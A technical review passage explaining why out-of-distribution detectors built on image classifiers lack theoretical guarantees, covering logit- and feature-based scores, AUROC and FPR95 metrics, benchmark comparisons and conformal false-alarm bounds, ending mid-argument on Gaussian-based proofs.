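# Why out-of-distribution detectors built on deep classifiers lack theoretical guarantees

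## What is an out-of-distribution detector, and what would count as a guarantee?

An out-of-distribution detector decides whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from the distribution that produced the model's training data. Most detectors are built on an image classifier, a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. The list usually has no entry for "none of these", so the classifier gives every picture one of the known labels, even if the picture is unlike anything in the training data. The detector is meant to flag such pictures before anyone acts on their labels. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) describes several neighbouring fields that work on much the same problem under other names and with other test protocols.

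A classifier trained to name the type of tissue in microscope slides of the colon might receive a chest X-ray because someone mislabeled a batch of files. It would still return a tissue type, possibly with a probability of 97%. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) lists this accident among the ways stray inputs reach working systems. Slides from the same source as the training slides are in-distribution (ID). The X-ray is out-of-distribution (OOD) because it comes from a different distribution, here one that contains none of the classifier's classes.

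### From an image to a score

An image x enters the network as a list of pixel values. The encoder, f, is the part of the network that turns this list into a much shorter one, the feature vector z. In ResNet-18, a common image network, the encoder reduces a 224 by 224 colour image from 150,528 numbers to 512. The last layer then uses z to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each class. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum, so logits of 4, 1 and 0 become about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, which add up to 1 before rounding. The probabilities add up to 1 even for an X-ray that fits none of the classes, because softmax only divides probability among the classes on the list.

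A detector reduces all this to a single number. In *An Algorithm for Out-of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2020) write the general recipe in two steps: compute z = f(x), then compute a score d(z). The score may be the largest softmax probability, or a measure of how close z is to the feature vectors of the training slides. Logits and probabilities are computed from z, so the recipe covers them too. Here, a higher score means "more like the training data" (some papers use the opposite sign), and the detector flags any input whose score falls below a threshold.

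Researchers disagree about which inputs a detector should flag. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish semantic shift, where the input belongs to a class absent from training, from covariate shift, where the class is familiar but the conditions have changed, as with noise, another scanner, or a cartoon in place of a photograph. The classifier has no correct label to give under semantic shift, but under covariate shift it has one and may well find it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large benchmark of detectors, therefore count a blurry photograph of a dog as ID and want the system to keep calling it a dog. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, a set of medical benchmarks, argue that in their field, flagging a new scanner's images may be more useful when training data are too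 scarce for a classifier to cope with them.

Researchers also grade OOD inputs by how closely they resemble the training data. In the tissue benchmark of Gutbrod and colleagues, slides of other tumour types, some of them from dogs, are near OOD, and cells from cervical and breast samples prepared for other medical purposes are far OOD. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, is so varied that Zhang and colleagues could not sort its OOD datasets by meaning, so they sorted them by how well existing detectors did. In that benchmark, "far" therefore means "easy for existing detectors", and the label can hardly explain why those detectors did well.

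### Measuring a detector

Suppose that a detector gives these scores, out of 100, to twenty tissue slides and five chest X-rays. The numbers are invented.

| Inputs | Scores |
|---|---|
| 20 tissue slides (ID) | 99, 98, 97, 96, 95, 94, 93, 92, 91, 90, 88, 86, 84, 82, 80, 75, 70, 65, 55, 40 |
| 5 chest X-rays (OOD) | 89, 72, 60, 35, 30 |

With the threshold at 74, four of the 20 slides fall below it (70, 65, 55 and 40), so the false-alarm rate, the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged, is 20%. Four of the five X-rays also fall below it, so the detection rate, the share of OOD inputs correctly flagged, is 80%. Lowering the threshold to 50 reduces the false-alarm rate to 5%, but also reduces the detection rate to 40%.

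AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. The 20 slides and 5 X-rays here form 100 pairs. Ten slides score above the X-ray at 89, sixteen above the one at 72, eighteen above the one at 60, and all twenty above each of the last two. That makes 84 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.84. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC can also fall below 0.5. On images of robotic instruments operating on pigs' kidneys, Gutbrod and colleagues found that detectors relying on the classifier's outputs averaged 0.34, which means that the OOD images usually scored higher than the ID images.

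FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. A threshold of 50 accepts nineteen of the twenty slides, which is 95%. It also accepts three of the five X-rays (89, 72 and 60), so FPR95 is 60%. A detector with an AUROC of 0.84 can therefore still accept most of the X-rays. The definition of FPR95 varies between papers. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, set the threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs and report the share of ID inputs flagged by mistake. On the scores above, catching at least 95% of the X-rays means catching all five, which wrongly flags 50% of the slides.

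Suppose five photographs of textures, scoring 89, 87, 85, 83 and 81, replace the X-rays, while the detector, the slides and the threshold of 74 stay the same. AUROC falls to 0.60, FPR95 rises to 100%, and the detection rate drops from 80% to zero. The false-alarm rate stays at 20% because it depends only on the slides.

### Four things a guarantee can mean

Liang and colleagues assert that detectors built on a classifier have "no theoretical guarantee". Whether that is true depends on what one wants guaranteed, and people use the word "guarantee" for at least four different promises.

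A limit on false alarms is the easiest guarantee to obtain. A raw score has no threshold known to keep false alarms below a chosen rate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, provide one by holding back n ID examples from training and ranking each new input against them. If k of the held-back examples score no higher than the new input, its conformal p-value is (k + 1)/(n + 1). With the twenty slides above as the held-back examples, an X-ray scoring 35 has none at or below it and gets 1/21, about 0.048, while an X-ray scoring 60 has two and gets 3/21, about 0.14. A rule that flags p-values of 0.05 or less flags the first X-ray but not the second. The probability of a false alarm is 1/21, because a twenty-first slide from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the ranking, and only the lowest place triggers the flag.

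That argument doesn't depend on what the score means. A detector that assigned scores at random would have the same guarantee, and the guarantee could hold even if the detector accepted all the texture photographs above. The guarantee also requires new ID inputs to come from the same distribution as the held-back ones, and a new scanner would break that condition. The limit on false alarms holds on average over possible sets of held-back examples. With 99 held-back slides and a 5% target, the true false-alarm rate typically differs from the target by about two percentage points, according to a formula that Novello and colleagues take from Bates and colleagues. With 9,999 slides, the difference is about 0.2 points. Bates and colleagues therefore add a stricter version that holds, with a stated confidence, for the particular set in use, though it sometimes catches fewer outliers. *Everywhere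 Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) extends this line of work by deriving upper bounds on the share of false alarms among all flagged inputs.

Limiting misses is much harder, because it concerns inputs that nobody has collected. If a detector accepts even one picture of something other than tissue, an OOD distribution made up entirely of such accepted pictures gives it a detection rate of zero. For this reason, Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, call detection against arbitrary OOD distributions ill-posed. A guarantee about misses has to name a family of OOD distributions and cover every member. Suppose, for example, that every OOD image differs from every possible ID image by more than some known distance τ. A detector that accepts an input only when it lies within τ of a training image then never misses, because no OOD image can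 lie that close to one. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove results for this family and several others. Such a guarantee applies to real stray inputs only if they belong to the family, which the theorem cannot establish.

The same rule also illustrates a guarantee about what happens as the training data grows. With few training slides, the rule raises many false alarms, since an ordinary new slide may lie far from all of them. As the collection grows, the gaps close and the error shrinks towards zero. Learning theory uses "guarantee" in this sense, and *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) studies whether a demanding form of it is possible, in which a single algorithm learns to detect many OOD distributions without anyone specifying which ones. A proof of this sort may establish nothing about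 the detector a hospital has today, with its current slides.

A certificate bounds a model's output for every input in a stated region. For example, one might prove that the top softmax probability for a given chest X-ray stays at or below 30% even if each pixel value changes by up to one brightness step. Testing could never establish this, because each of the 150,528 values can go up, go down or stay the same, which makes up to 3 to the power of 150,528 images. The proof has to bound the network's arithmetic over the whole region, and it doesn't cover inputs outside that region. Seleznova and colleagues offer a related one-sided certificate for single inputs. Under their assumptions, it can establish that an input lies outside the support of the ID distribution (the set of inputs that the distribution can produce), but not that an input lies inside it. They describe such guarantees as rare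 in a mostly empirical field.

### Why a good benchmark result is none of these

Ordinary test accuracy also comes from sampling an enormous space, and people rightly rely on it. If 10,000 test slides come from the same distribution as next year's slides, accuracy on the test slides gives a statistical bound on accuracy for next year's. The OOD half of a benchmark gives no such bound for OOD inputs in general, because it isn't a random sample of them. Zhang and colleagues test ImageNet detectors on five OOD datasets, which are public collections whose classes do not overlap with ImageNet's. Their results support conclusions about further pictures from those five sources, but not from a sixth, because the five were not drawn at random from the possible OOD distributions. Such a random draw is hard even to define. There are 256 to the power of 150,528 possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels,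 and nearly all of them are OOD for any classifier.

In real data, as in the invented example, an unchanged detector can fail when the OOD pictures change. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on colon tissue and used its largest softmax probability as the score. FPR95 was 3.3% on chest X-rays, 38.2% on handwritten digits and 96.1% on photographs of textures, which a pathologist could easily tell apart from tissue. A detector that measures distance in feature space had an FPR95 of 16.7% on the X-rays and 13.2% on the textures. Anyone who had tested only on X-rays would have picked the softmax score without learning that it fails on textures.

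Rankings also change between benchmarks. In the medical comparison by Gutbrod and colleagues, the best detector combines feature distances from several layers of the network. It averaged an AUROC of 0.96 on near OOD, against 0.53 for the largest softmax probability. On near OOD for ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues measured 0.50 for the same feature-distance detector and 0.76 for the largest softmax probability. Gutbrod and colleagues distrust their 0.96 figure because they conclude that much of the detector's success came from detecting changes in imaging conditions. It separated tumour slides almost perfectly when they came from another laboratory and scanner, but did far worse on a new tumour type from the same scanner and institution as the training slides. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) had already found that, under a more realistic test, the detectors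 of the time approached random guessing as the images became larger and more lifelike.

The ID half of a benchmark is closer to a guarantee than the OOD half, because the correction of Bates and colleagues can turn its false-alarm rate into a proper bound. Without that correction, the reported rate is an estimate, and Novello and colleagues show that a finite test set can make it too optimistic. For misses, each OOD dataset is at best one member of a family. A score at one training-set size does not establish what happens as the set grows, and testing individual images, however many, does not establish a result for a whole region.

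The good benchmark results are still real. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because benchmark data have favourable properties, such as a clear gap between ID and OOD inputs. If they are right, a high AUROC partly reflects the datasets, and a hospital can rely on it only to the extent that its own stray files share those properties.

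## How do detectors turn a classifier's outputs and features into a score?

Most detectors use a classifier that has already been trained, so designing a detector means choosing the score d(z). No score can recover information that the encoder left out of z. The earliest scores use only the logits. Later ones measure how far z lies from the feature vectors of the training images, alter z before computing the logits, or combine logits with features.

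### Scores computed from the logits

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) introduced the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability. If ℓ_c is the logit of class c, the score is the largest value of exp(ℓ_c) / Σ exp(ℓ_j), where the sum runs over all classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that OOD inputs tend to get lower top probabilities than ID inputs that the classifier labels correctly. They also warned against treating the probability as a measure of confidence, since a classifier of handwritten digits gave pure noise an average top probability of 91%. The score still separated digits from that noise with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits usually got even higher probabilities.

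The score goes wrong on familiar images that could belong to either of two classes. ImageNet contains many breeds of dog, and a classifier that can't decide between two of them may give each a probability near 0.5. The detector may then flag an ordinary dog. For this reason Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed using the largest logit itself, which doesn't shrink when a second class also gets a high logit. A year later Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score, log Σ exp(ℓ_j), which adds up the evidence for every class. (They define energy as the negative of this number.)

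Three invented inputs to a three-class classifier show how the scores differ.

| Logits | Maximum probability | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1, 0) | 0.98 | 5 | 5.02 |
| (5, 5, 0) | 0.50 | 5 | 5.70 |
| (1, −3, −4) | 0.98 | 1 | 1.02 |

The second input looks much less familiar than the first by maximum probability, more familiar by the energy score, and equally familiar by maximum logit. The scores disagree because, as Liu and colleagues show, the logarithm of the maximum probability equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. Raising a second class's logit to match the first raises the energy score without changing the maximum logit, so the maximum probability falls. The energy score is right if the picture shows a dog between two breeds, and the maximum probability is right if it shows an unknown animal that resembles both. The logits (5, 5, 0) are compatible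 with either case, so they cannot distinguish doubt about the label from unfamiliarity.

The third input has the logits of the first with 4 subtracted from each. Softmax cancels any constant added to all the logits, so the maximum probability is the same for both inputs. Liu and colleagues give a real example from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A CIFAR-10 image and a picture of a house number got maximum probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. Over six OOD datasets, using the energy score instead of the maximum probability reduced the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two of the six datasets.

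The energy score also has weaknesses. It can be higher for many weak matches than for one strong match. An ImageNet input whose 1,000 logits are all 0 scores 6.9, more than an input with one logit of 5 and the rest far below zero. The usual training loss also doesn't directly fix the overall level of the logits, which the energy score relies on. The loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, so it is identical for the first and third inputs in the table.

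The gains from the maximum logit were uneven too. On a classifier of scene photographs, Hendrycks and colleagues found that it raised the mean AUROC from 0.76 to 0.86. Much of that gain came from computer-generated blobs, where AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.98. On photographs of unfamiliar kinds of scene, it rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) later found that some of the other logits also help to identify OOD inputs. Adding a selection of them to the maximum logit lowered FPR95 on ImageNet by 6.73% compared with using the maximum logit alone.

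ODIN, an older method, keeps the maximum probability but computes it differently. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, first divide every logit by a temperature T, which they set as high as 1,000. At T = 1 the top probability depends mostly on the closest rival class, but at T = 1,000 all the probabilities are nearly equal, and the order of the scores depends almost entirely on how far the largest logit exceeds the average logit. That gap is 3 for (5, 1, 0) and about 1.7 for (5, 5, 0), so the detector still scores the first as more familiar. The gap is also 3 for (1, −3, −4), which is (5, 1, 0) with 4 subtracted from every logit, so the score still doesn't change when all the logits shift by the same amount.

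ODIN then computes the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the top probability, moves every pixel by a tiny step ε in that direction, and scores the altered image. This step tends to raise the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images. With a CIFAR-10 classifier and crops of unrelated photographs as OOD inputs, the two changes together reduced FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. However, Liang, Li and Srikant chose T and ε using 1,000 images from each OOD dataset on which they then tested. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, object that such images are often unavailable in advance. Liang, Li and Srikant partly address this objection by reporting that the choice of OOD images for tuning hardly seemed to matter.

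Even within this family, the ranking of the scores can depend on how the classifier was trained. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning* (2026) reports results for bird-species classifiers that learn their classes in successive batches. With the dataset split into five batches, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.84 and the maximum probability 0.79. With the same dataset split into twenty, the maximum probability had an AUROC of 0.80, while the maximum logit fell to 0.78 and the energy score to 0.73.

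### Distances between feature vectors

Lee and colleagues proposed leaving the logits aside and asking whether z lies near the feature vectors of any training class. Straight-line distance would treat every direction alike, although features vary a lot in some directions and little in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. If a class's features have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a deviation of 5 adds 0.25 to the squared distance in the first direction and 25 in the second. The full score is

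d(z) = max over c of −(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

where μ_c is the mean feature vector of class c and Σ is a covariance matrix, shared by all classes, that records how the features vary together.

This amounts to modelling each class's features as a Gaussian and scoring z by its density under the nearest one. Lee and colleagues motivate the model by showing that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance produce exactly the softmax form of classifier. But a softmax classifier's features can be distributed differently. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, with images of house numbers as OOD inputs and a threshold accepting 95% of ID images, the plain score detected 55% of the house numbers, against 32% for the maximum probability. Adding an ODIN-like adjustment of the image and combining distances from several layers raised the detection rate to 96%.

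Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the Gaussian assumption on trained features and rejected it. Their method assumes no particular distribution. It scales each feature vector to length 1 and uses the negative distance to the k-th closest training vector as the score. On CIFAR-10, with k = 50, the average FPR95 was 29%, compared with 38% for the Mahalanobis score on the same network. The scaling was essential to good results, but it removes information about the feature vector's original length from the score.

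Distances become less informative as the number of features grows. *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ghosal, Sun and Li, 2024) gives the example of 50,000 points spread evenly through a cube with 2,048 dimensions and sides of length 1. A smaller cube that holds ten of them needs sides of about 0.996, so the nearest neighbours are spread over nearly the whole space. The problem is milder for real features, which aren't spread evenly. But Ghosal and colleagues also prove a bound for nearest-neighbour density estimates, and its error term worsens with dimension because it contains (k/N)^(1/m), for k neighbours, N training images and m features. With k = 10 and N = 50,000, this quantity is 0.43 for ten features and 0.996 for 2,048. They note that using too few features can also hurt detection, because it can remove the differences that separate ID from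 OOD inputs.

### Changing the features first

A third approach uses the logits but alters z before computing them. In *ReAct*, Sun, Guo and Li (2021) noticed that OOD images often produce a few unusually large feature values in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and that these can inflate the logits. ReAct replaces every value z_i with min(z_i, c), where c is a cutoff. With c = 1, the features (0.5, 0.8, 6) become (0.5, 0.8, 1), and the logit for a class that gives each feature a weight of 1 drops from 7.3 to 2.3. The detector then computes the energy score as usual.

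Clipping feature values at the 90th percentile of ID values, ReAct reduced the average FPR95 on four OOD datasets from 58% to 31%. With clipping at the 65th percentile, FPR95 was 75%, worse than without clipping. Sun, Guo and Li chose the percentile using images of random noise, without requiring examples from the test datasets. Their reasoning also depends on OOD images producing large feature values, which may not happen in another network.

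*Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) introduced ASH, which instead sets the smallest features to zero, often 90% of them. Its best-known version multiplies the rest by exp(s₁/s₂), where s₁ is the sum of the features before pruning and s₂ the sum afterwards. If the surviving features hold half of the original total, the multiplier is e², about 7.4. This version reduced FPR95 to 23% in the ResNet-50 test, compared with 31% for ReAct and 50% for pruning without rescaling. Djurisic and colleagues argue that trained features contain far more than classification needs, so a detector can simplify them heavily. They tested only convolutional networks, whose features are typically zero or small, with a few large values.

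### What the logits ignore

The logits are Wz plus a constant for each class, where z is the feature vector and each row of the matrix W is the weight vector of one class. Suppose a classifier has three features and two classes with weight vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The feature vectors (5, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 40) then both give Wz = (5, 1), so any score computed from the logits is the same for both, even if no training image had a third feature above 2. A distance score computed from the features would separate them.

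The directions that W maps to zero form its null space. A ResNet-50 for ImageNet has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so its null space has at least 1,048 dimensions. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work that altered images drastically while confining the change in their features to the null space. The classifier remained confident even though the altered images resembled nothing in the training data. But ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer, has only 768 features for the same 1,000 classes, so its W may have no null space, in which case the logits determine z completely.

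ViM combines the energy score with a measure of how unusual z is. It finds the directions in which the training features vary most, which it calls the principal subspace, and measures the length of the part of z that lies outside it. This leftover part is the residual. The principal subspace comes from the training features rather than from W, so the residual isn't the same as the null-space part of z. ViM multiplies the residual's length by a constant α to make it comparable with the logits, and treats the result as the logit of an extra "unfamiliar" class. Ranking inputs by the probability of that class is equivalent to using

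d = log Σ exp(ℓ_j) − α × (length of the residual).

If two inputs both have the logits (5, 1, 0) but have scaled residuals of 2 and 8, ViM scores them 3.02 and −2.98, whereas any score based only on logits would rate them equally. On one large ImageNet network, ViM had an average AUROC of 0.909 across four OOD datasets, against 0.866 for the best alternative. However, its residual term ignores class, which the energy term has to make up for. Wang and colleagues suggest that ignoring class is why residual scores alone do worse on iNaturalist, a dataset of plants and animals where telling ID from OOD requires fine distinctions between species.

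### CORE and the second half of the feature vector

*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) divides z differently, into the part that lies along the predicted class's weight vector w, written z∥, and the remainder, z⊥, which is orthogonal to w. For each class, it averages the remainders of the training images and stores the direction of that average. A new image gets a "membership" score, the cosine of the angle between its remainder and the stored direction for its predicted class. CORE puts this score and the energy score on a common scale, using their means and standard deviations on training data, and adds them.

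Among logit-based scores, only the maximum logit depends on z∥ alone. The others also depend on the residual, because the other classes' weights act on it. Taken literally, then, the stated motivation that logit-based scores miss the information in the residual holds only for the maximum logit. For example, suppose the predicted class has weight vector (1, 0, 0) and a second class has (0.6, 0.8, 0). The feature vectors (5, 2, 1) and (5, −2, 1) have the same z∥, (5, 0, 0), but different residuals. Their logits are (5, 4.6) and (5, 1.4), so their maximum probabilities are 0.60 and 0.97, and their energy scores are 5.51 and 5.03.

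Yang, Kim and Bahk acknowledge this "cross-talk" and argue that it is limited when training has spread the class weight vectors evenly, as in a pattern called neural collapse. But even spacing seems to strengthen the objection. Any two of 1,000 evenly spread weight vectors of length 1 have a dot product of −1/999, so z∥ contributes almost nothing to the other 999 logits, and nearly everything in them comes from the residual.

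The membership score can still be useful because it compares the residual with a stored pattern for the class, which the energy score never does. On ViT-B/16, where the logits may contain everything in z, the membership score alone had an AUROC of 0.823, compared with 0.793 for the energy score. If W has no null space there, the improvement comes from this comparison and not from information that the logits lack.

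Orthogonality also doesn't make the two scores statistically independent, though the paper suggests it roughly should. Their correlation on ID images ranged from 0.06 to 0.49 across five networks. Because the scores are added, a high value on one can offset a low value on the other, so one low score may not be enough to flag an input. For example, an input with an energy score three standard deviations above average and a membership score two below gets a total of +1, which rates it as more familiar than a typical ID image.

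### No score leads across networks

Yang, Kim and Bahk compared CORE with 16 other scores in five settings. Two used convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The other three used ImageNet networks: the convolutional ResNet-50, ViT-B/16, and Swin-B, a transformer that processes images at several scales. Each AUROC below is an average over eight OOD datasets. ComboOOD adds a Mahalanobis score to a nearest-neighbour score.

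| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | Swin-B, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum probability | 0.782 | 0.744 | 0.788 | 0.799 | 0.850 |
| Maximum logit | 0.802 | 0.772 | 0.822 | 0.804 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.803 | 0.772 | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.840 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.663 | 0.775 | 0.636 | 0.772 | 0.879 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.815 | 0.808 | 0.730 | 0.448 | 0.836 |
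| ReAct | 0.804 | 0.759 | 0.862 | 0.818 | 0.867 |
| ASH | 0.808 | 0.774 | 0.837 | 0.368 | 0.534 |
| ViM | 0.803 | 0.785 | 0.824 | 0.774 | 0.896 |
| ComboOOD | 0.877 | 0.851 | 0.767 | 0.712 | 0.817 |
| CORE | 0.821 | 0.808 | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.907 |

CORE had the best average and was best or tied for best on all three ImageNet networks, but ComboOOD clearly beat it on both CIFAR-100 networks and had a slightly lower average FPR95 (58.7% against 59.2%). CORE did worse than the energy score it contains (0.774 against 0.792) when the CIFAR-100 ResNet-18 was tested with CIFAR-10 images as the OOD inputs. Yang, Kim and Bahk attribute this to the OOD images being so similar to the training classes that their residuals point the same way.

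The nearest-neighbour score is the most striking case, with 0.448 on ViT-B/16, worse than chance, and 0.836 on Swin-B. Much of that gap arose because, for ImageNet, each method that needed training images got only about 1% of them, roughly 13 per class. With the full training set, the nearest-neighbour score reached 0.778 on ViT-B/16 and 0.859 on Swin-B. With 10% of the images, however, both results were lower than with 1%, at 0.370 and 0.714. The small training sample can't explain ASH's collapse on the same networks, because ASH needs no training images. According to Yang, Kim and Bahk, ASH relies on most features being small or zero, and transformer features aren't distributed that way.

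Other recent comparisons also found no single best score. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested a new score on four convolutional ImageNet networks. Among the existing scores, the maximum logit had the best average AUROC and ViM had the best average FPR95, so the ranking depended on the measure even with the same networks and data. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes a newer shaping method that improved the energy score, ViM and a third score on four ID datasets. This supports the general idea behind ReAct and ASH but doesn't settle which score to combine with the shaping.

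*SABRE* (2026) treats choosing a detector under a limited budget as its own research problem. The choice is hard because a hospital lacks a representative sample of its future stray files on which it could test every score.

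## What has been proved in favour of these detectors, and under what assumptions?

Conformal p-values can limit false alarms for any detector score. Apart from learnability theorems and certificates, the proofs about missed OOD inputs either assume a model of the features or require a set of unlabelled inputs that includes some OOD ones.

### A limit on false alarms for any score

Suppose the hospital holds back 999 tissue slides from training, scores them, and flags any new input that scores below the 50th lowest. If the new input is another slide from the same source, the 1,000 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The hospital flags the new slide only if its score ranks among the lowest 50 of the 1,000, so by the same ranking argument as for a conformal p-value, the probability of a false alarm is 50/1,000, or 5%, and ties can only lower it.

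This 5% is an average over possible held-back sets. Bates and colleagues use an earlier result showing that the true rate for a particular set follows a Beta(50, 950) distribution, which has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. Slightly under half of the hospitals that followed this recipe would therefore have a true rate above 5%. Novello and colleagues checked the theory on photographs of house numbers. They formed 53 held-back sets of 10,000 images, aimed for a false-alarm rate of 10%, and estimated each set's true rate on the remaining 520,000 or so images. The spread of these estimates closely matched the predicted Beta distribution.

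A hospital that wants a limit for its own set can lower the threshold. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) uses the Beta distribution to calculate how far. With 999 slides, flagging inputs below the 41st lowest score instead of the 50th keeps the true rate at or below 5% with a probability of at least 90%. This guarantee applies to one threshold chosen in advance. The correction of Bates and colleagues is more cautious because it covers every threshold at once. With 1,000 held-back examples and 90% confidence, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes that this caution tends to reduce power (the ability to catch OOD inputs) somewhat.

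None of these limits covers OOD inputs that the detector fails to flag, because the argument doesn't use the scores of OOD inputs. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) uses a conformal threshold to flag unreliable predictions of actions' outcomes, and acknowledges that its guarantee applies only to ID data.

The held-back set also has to be free of outliers. Suppose that 30 of the 999 slides are stray files with the 30 lowest scores. The 50th lowest score is then the 20th lowest among the 969 genuine slides, so the false-alarm rate drops to 20/970, about 2%, and the detector becomes too lenient. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that contamination often has this effect, but that it can also raise the false-alarm rate above the limit if the outliers look more normal than the genuine examples.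 For example, if the 30 stray files had the highest scores instead, the rate would be 50/970, slightly above 5%.

### Testing many files at once

A false-alarm rate of 5% can still leave staff with mostly false alarms. If 10 of 10,000 incoming files are stray, the detector flags about 500 ordinary slides and at most 10 stray files. Bates and colleagues prove that the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can limit the expected share of false alarms among the flagged files. To limit this share to 5% for m files, the procedure sorts their p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05k/m, and flags the first k files.

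The proof must account for the p-values all depending on the same held-back slides, so that an unusual set shifts them all in the same direction. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure remains valid under this kind of dependence, but Fisher's test, which combines the p-values to decide whether a batch contains any OOD inputs, does not. Bates and colleagues show that, for large samples and a batch three times the size of the held-back set, Fisher's test gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%. They also derive a correction.

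A procedure can satisfy a limit on false alarms by flagging nothing. With 999 held-back slides, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001. With 10,000 incoming files, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can't flag files at 0.001 unless at least 200 of them have that p-value. Even if all ten stray files have it, only about ten ordinary slides will have it by chance, so the hospital will almost certainly get no flags. *Beyond Validity* (2026) studies such limits on power. It also points out that p-values valid for the particular held-back set don't by themselves limit the share of false alarms among the files flagged using that set.

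Other recent work refines these procedures but still depends on ID data. *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2026) weights the p-values of different inputs differently, but still assumes exchangeability. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* derives its bounds from the joint distribution of the ID inputs' p-values.

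### An ideal detector, given the features

One way to say something about the quality of a score is to assume a shape for the features. Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, assume that each class's features follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance matrix for every class, and that the k classes are equally common. If M_j is the squared Mahalanobis distance from z to the mean of class j, their score is

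GEM(z) = log [exp(−M₁/2) + … + exp(−M_k/2)].

Under these assumptions, the sum in brackets is the density of ID features at z multiplied by a constant, so GEM is the log density plus a constant. Any threshold on the density therefore corresponds to a threshold on GEM. Morteza and Li define the ideal detector as one that accepts an input when the ID density at z is high enough, so GEM with the corresponding threshold makes the same decisions.

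The older scores don't have this property. For example, with a single feature z and two classes with means of 2 and −2 and a variance of 1, the logits 2z − 2 and −2z − 2 give exactly the right class probabilities.

| z | Maximum probability | Energy score | GEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 10.00 | −8.00 |

The ID density is about 800 times higher at 0 than at 6, but 6 scores as more familiar under both the maximum probability and the energy score. Under the energy score, 6 even scores as more familiar than 2, the centre of a class. The training loss doesn't determine the overall level of the logits, so it doesn't favour the level that would make the energy score match GEM.

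The Mahalanobis score uses only the nearest class, whereas GEM sums over all classes. On GEM's scale, the two differ by at most log k for k classes, which is 4.6 for 100 classes. They performed almost the same in experiments. With a CIFAR-100 classifier and six OOD datasets, Morteza and Li report an average FPR95 of 57.0% for both, against 73.6% for the energy score. On CIFAR-10, GEM had 37.2%, the Mahalanobis score 37.0% and the energy score 33.0%. The large gain on CIFAR-100 thus came from Mahalanobis distances, which Lee and colleagues had already proposed, and not from summing over the classes, the change that makes the score ideal.

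Morteza and Li also prove bounds for the case where the OOD features form one Gaussian cluster with the same covariance as the classes. Let S be the sum inside the logarithm of GEM, and let a_j be half the Mahalanobis distance between the mean of class j and the mean of the OOD cluster. The theorem has two parts:

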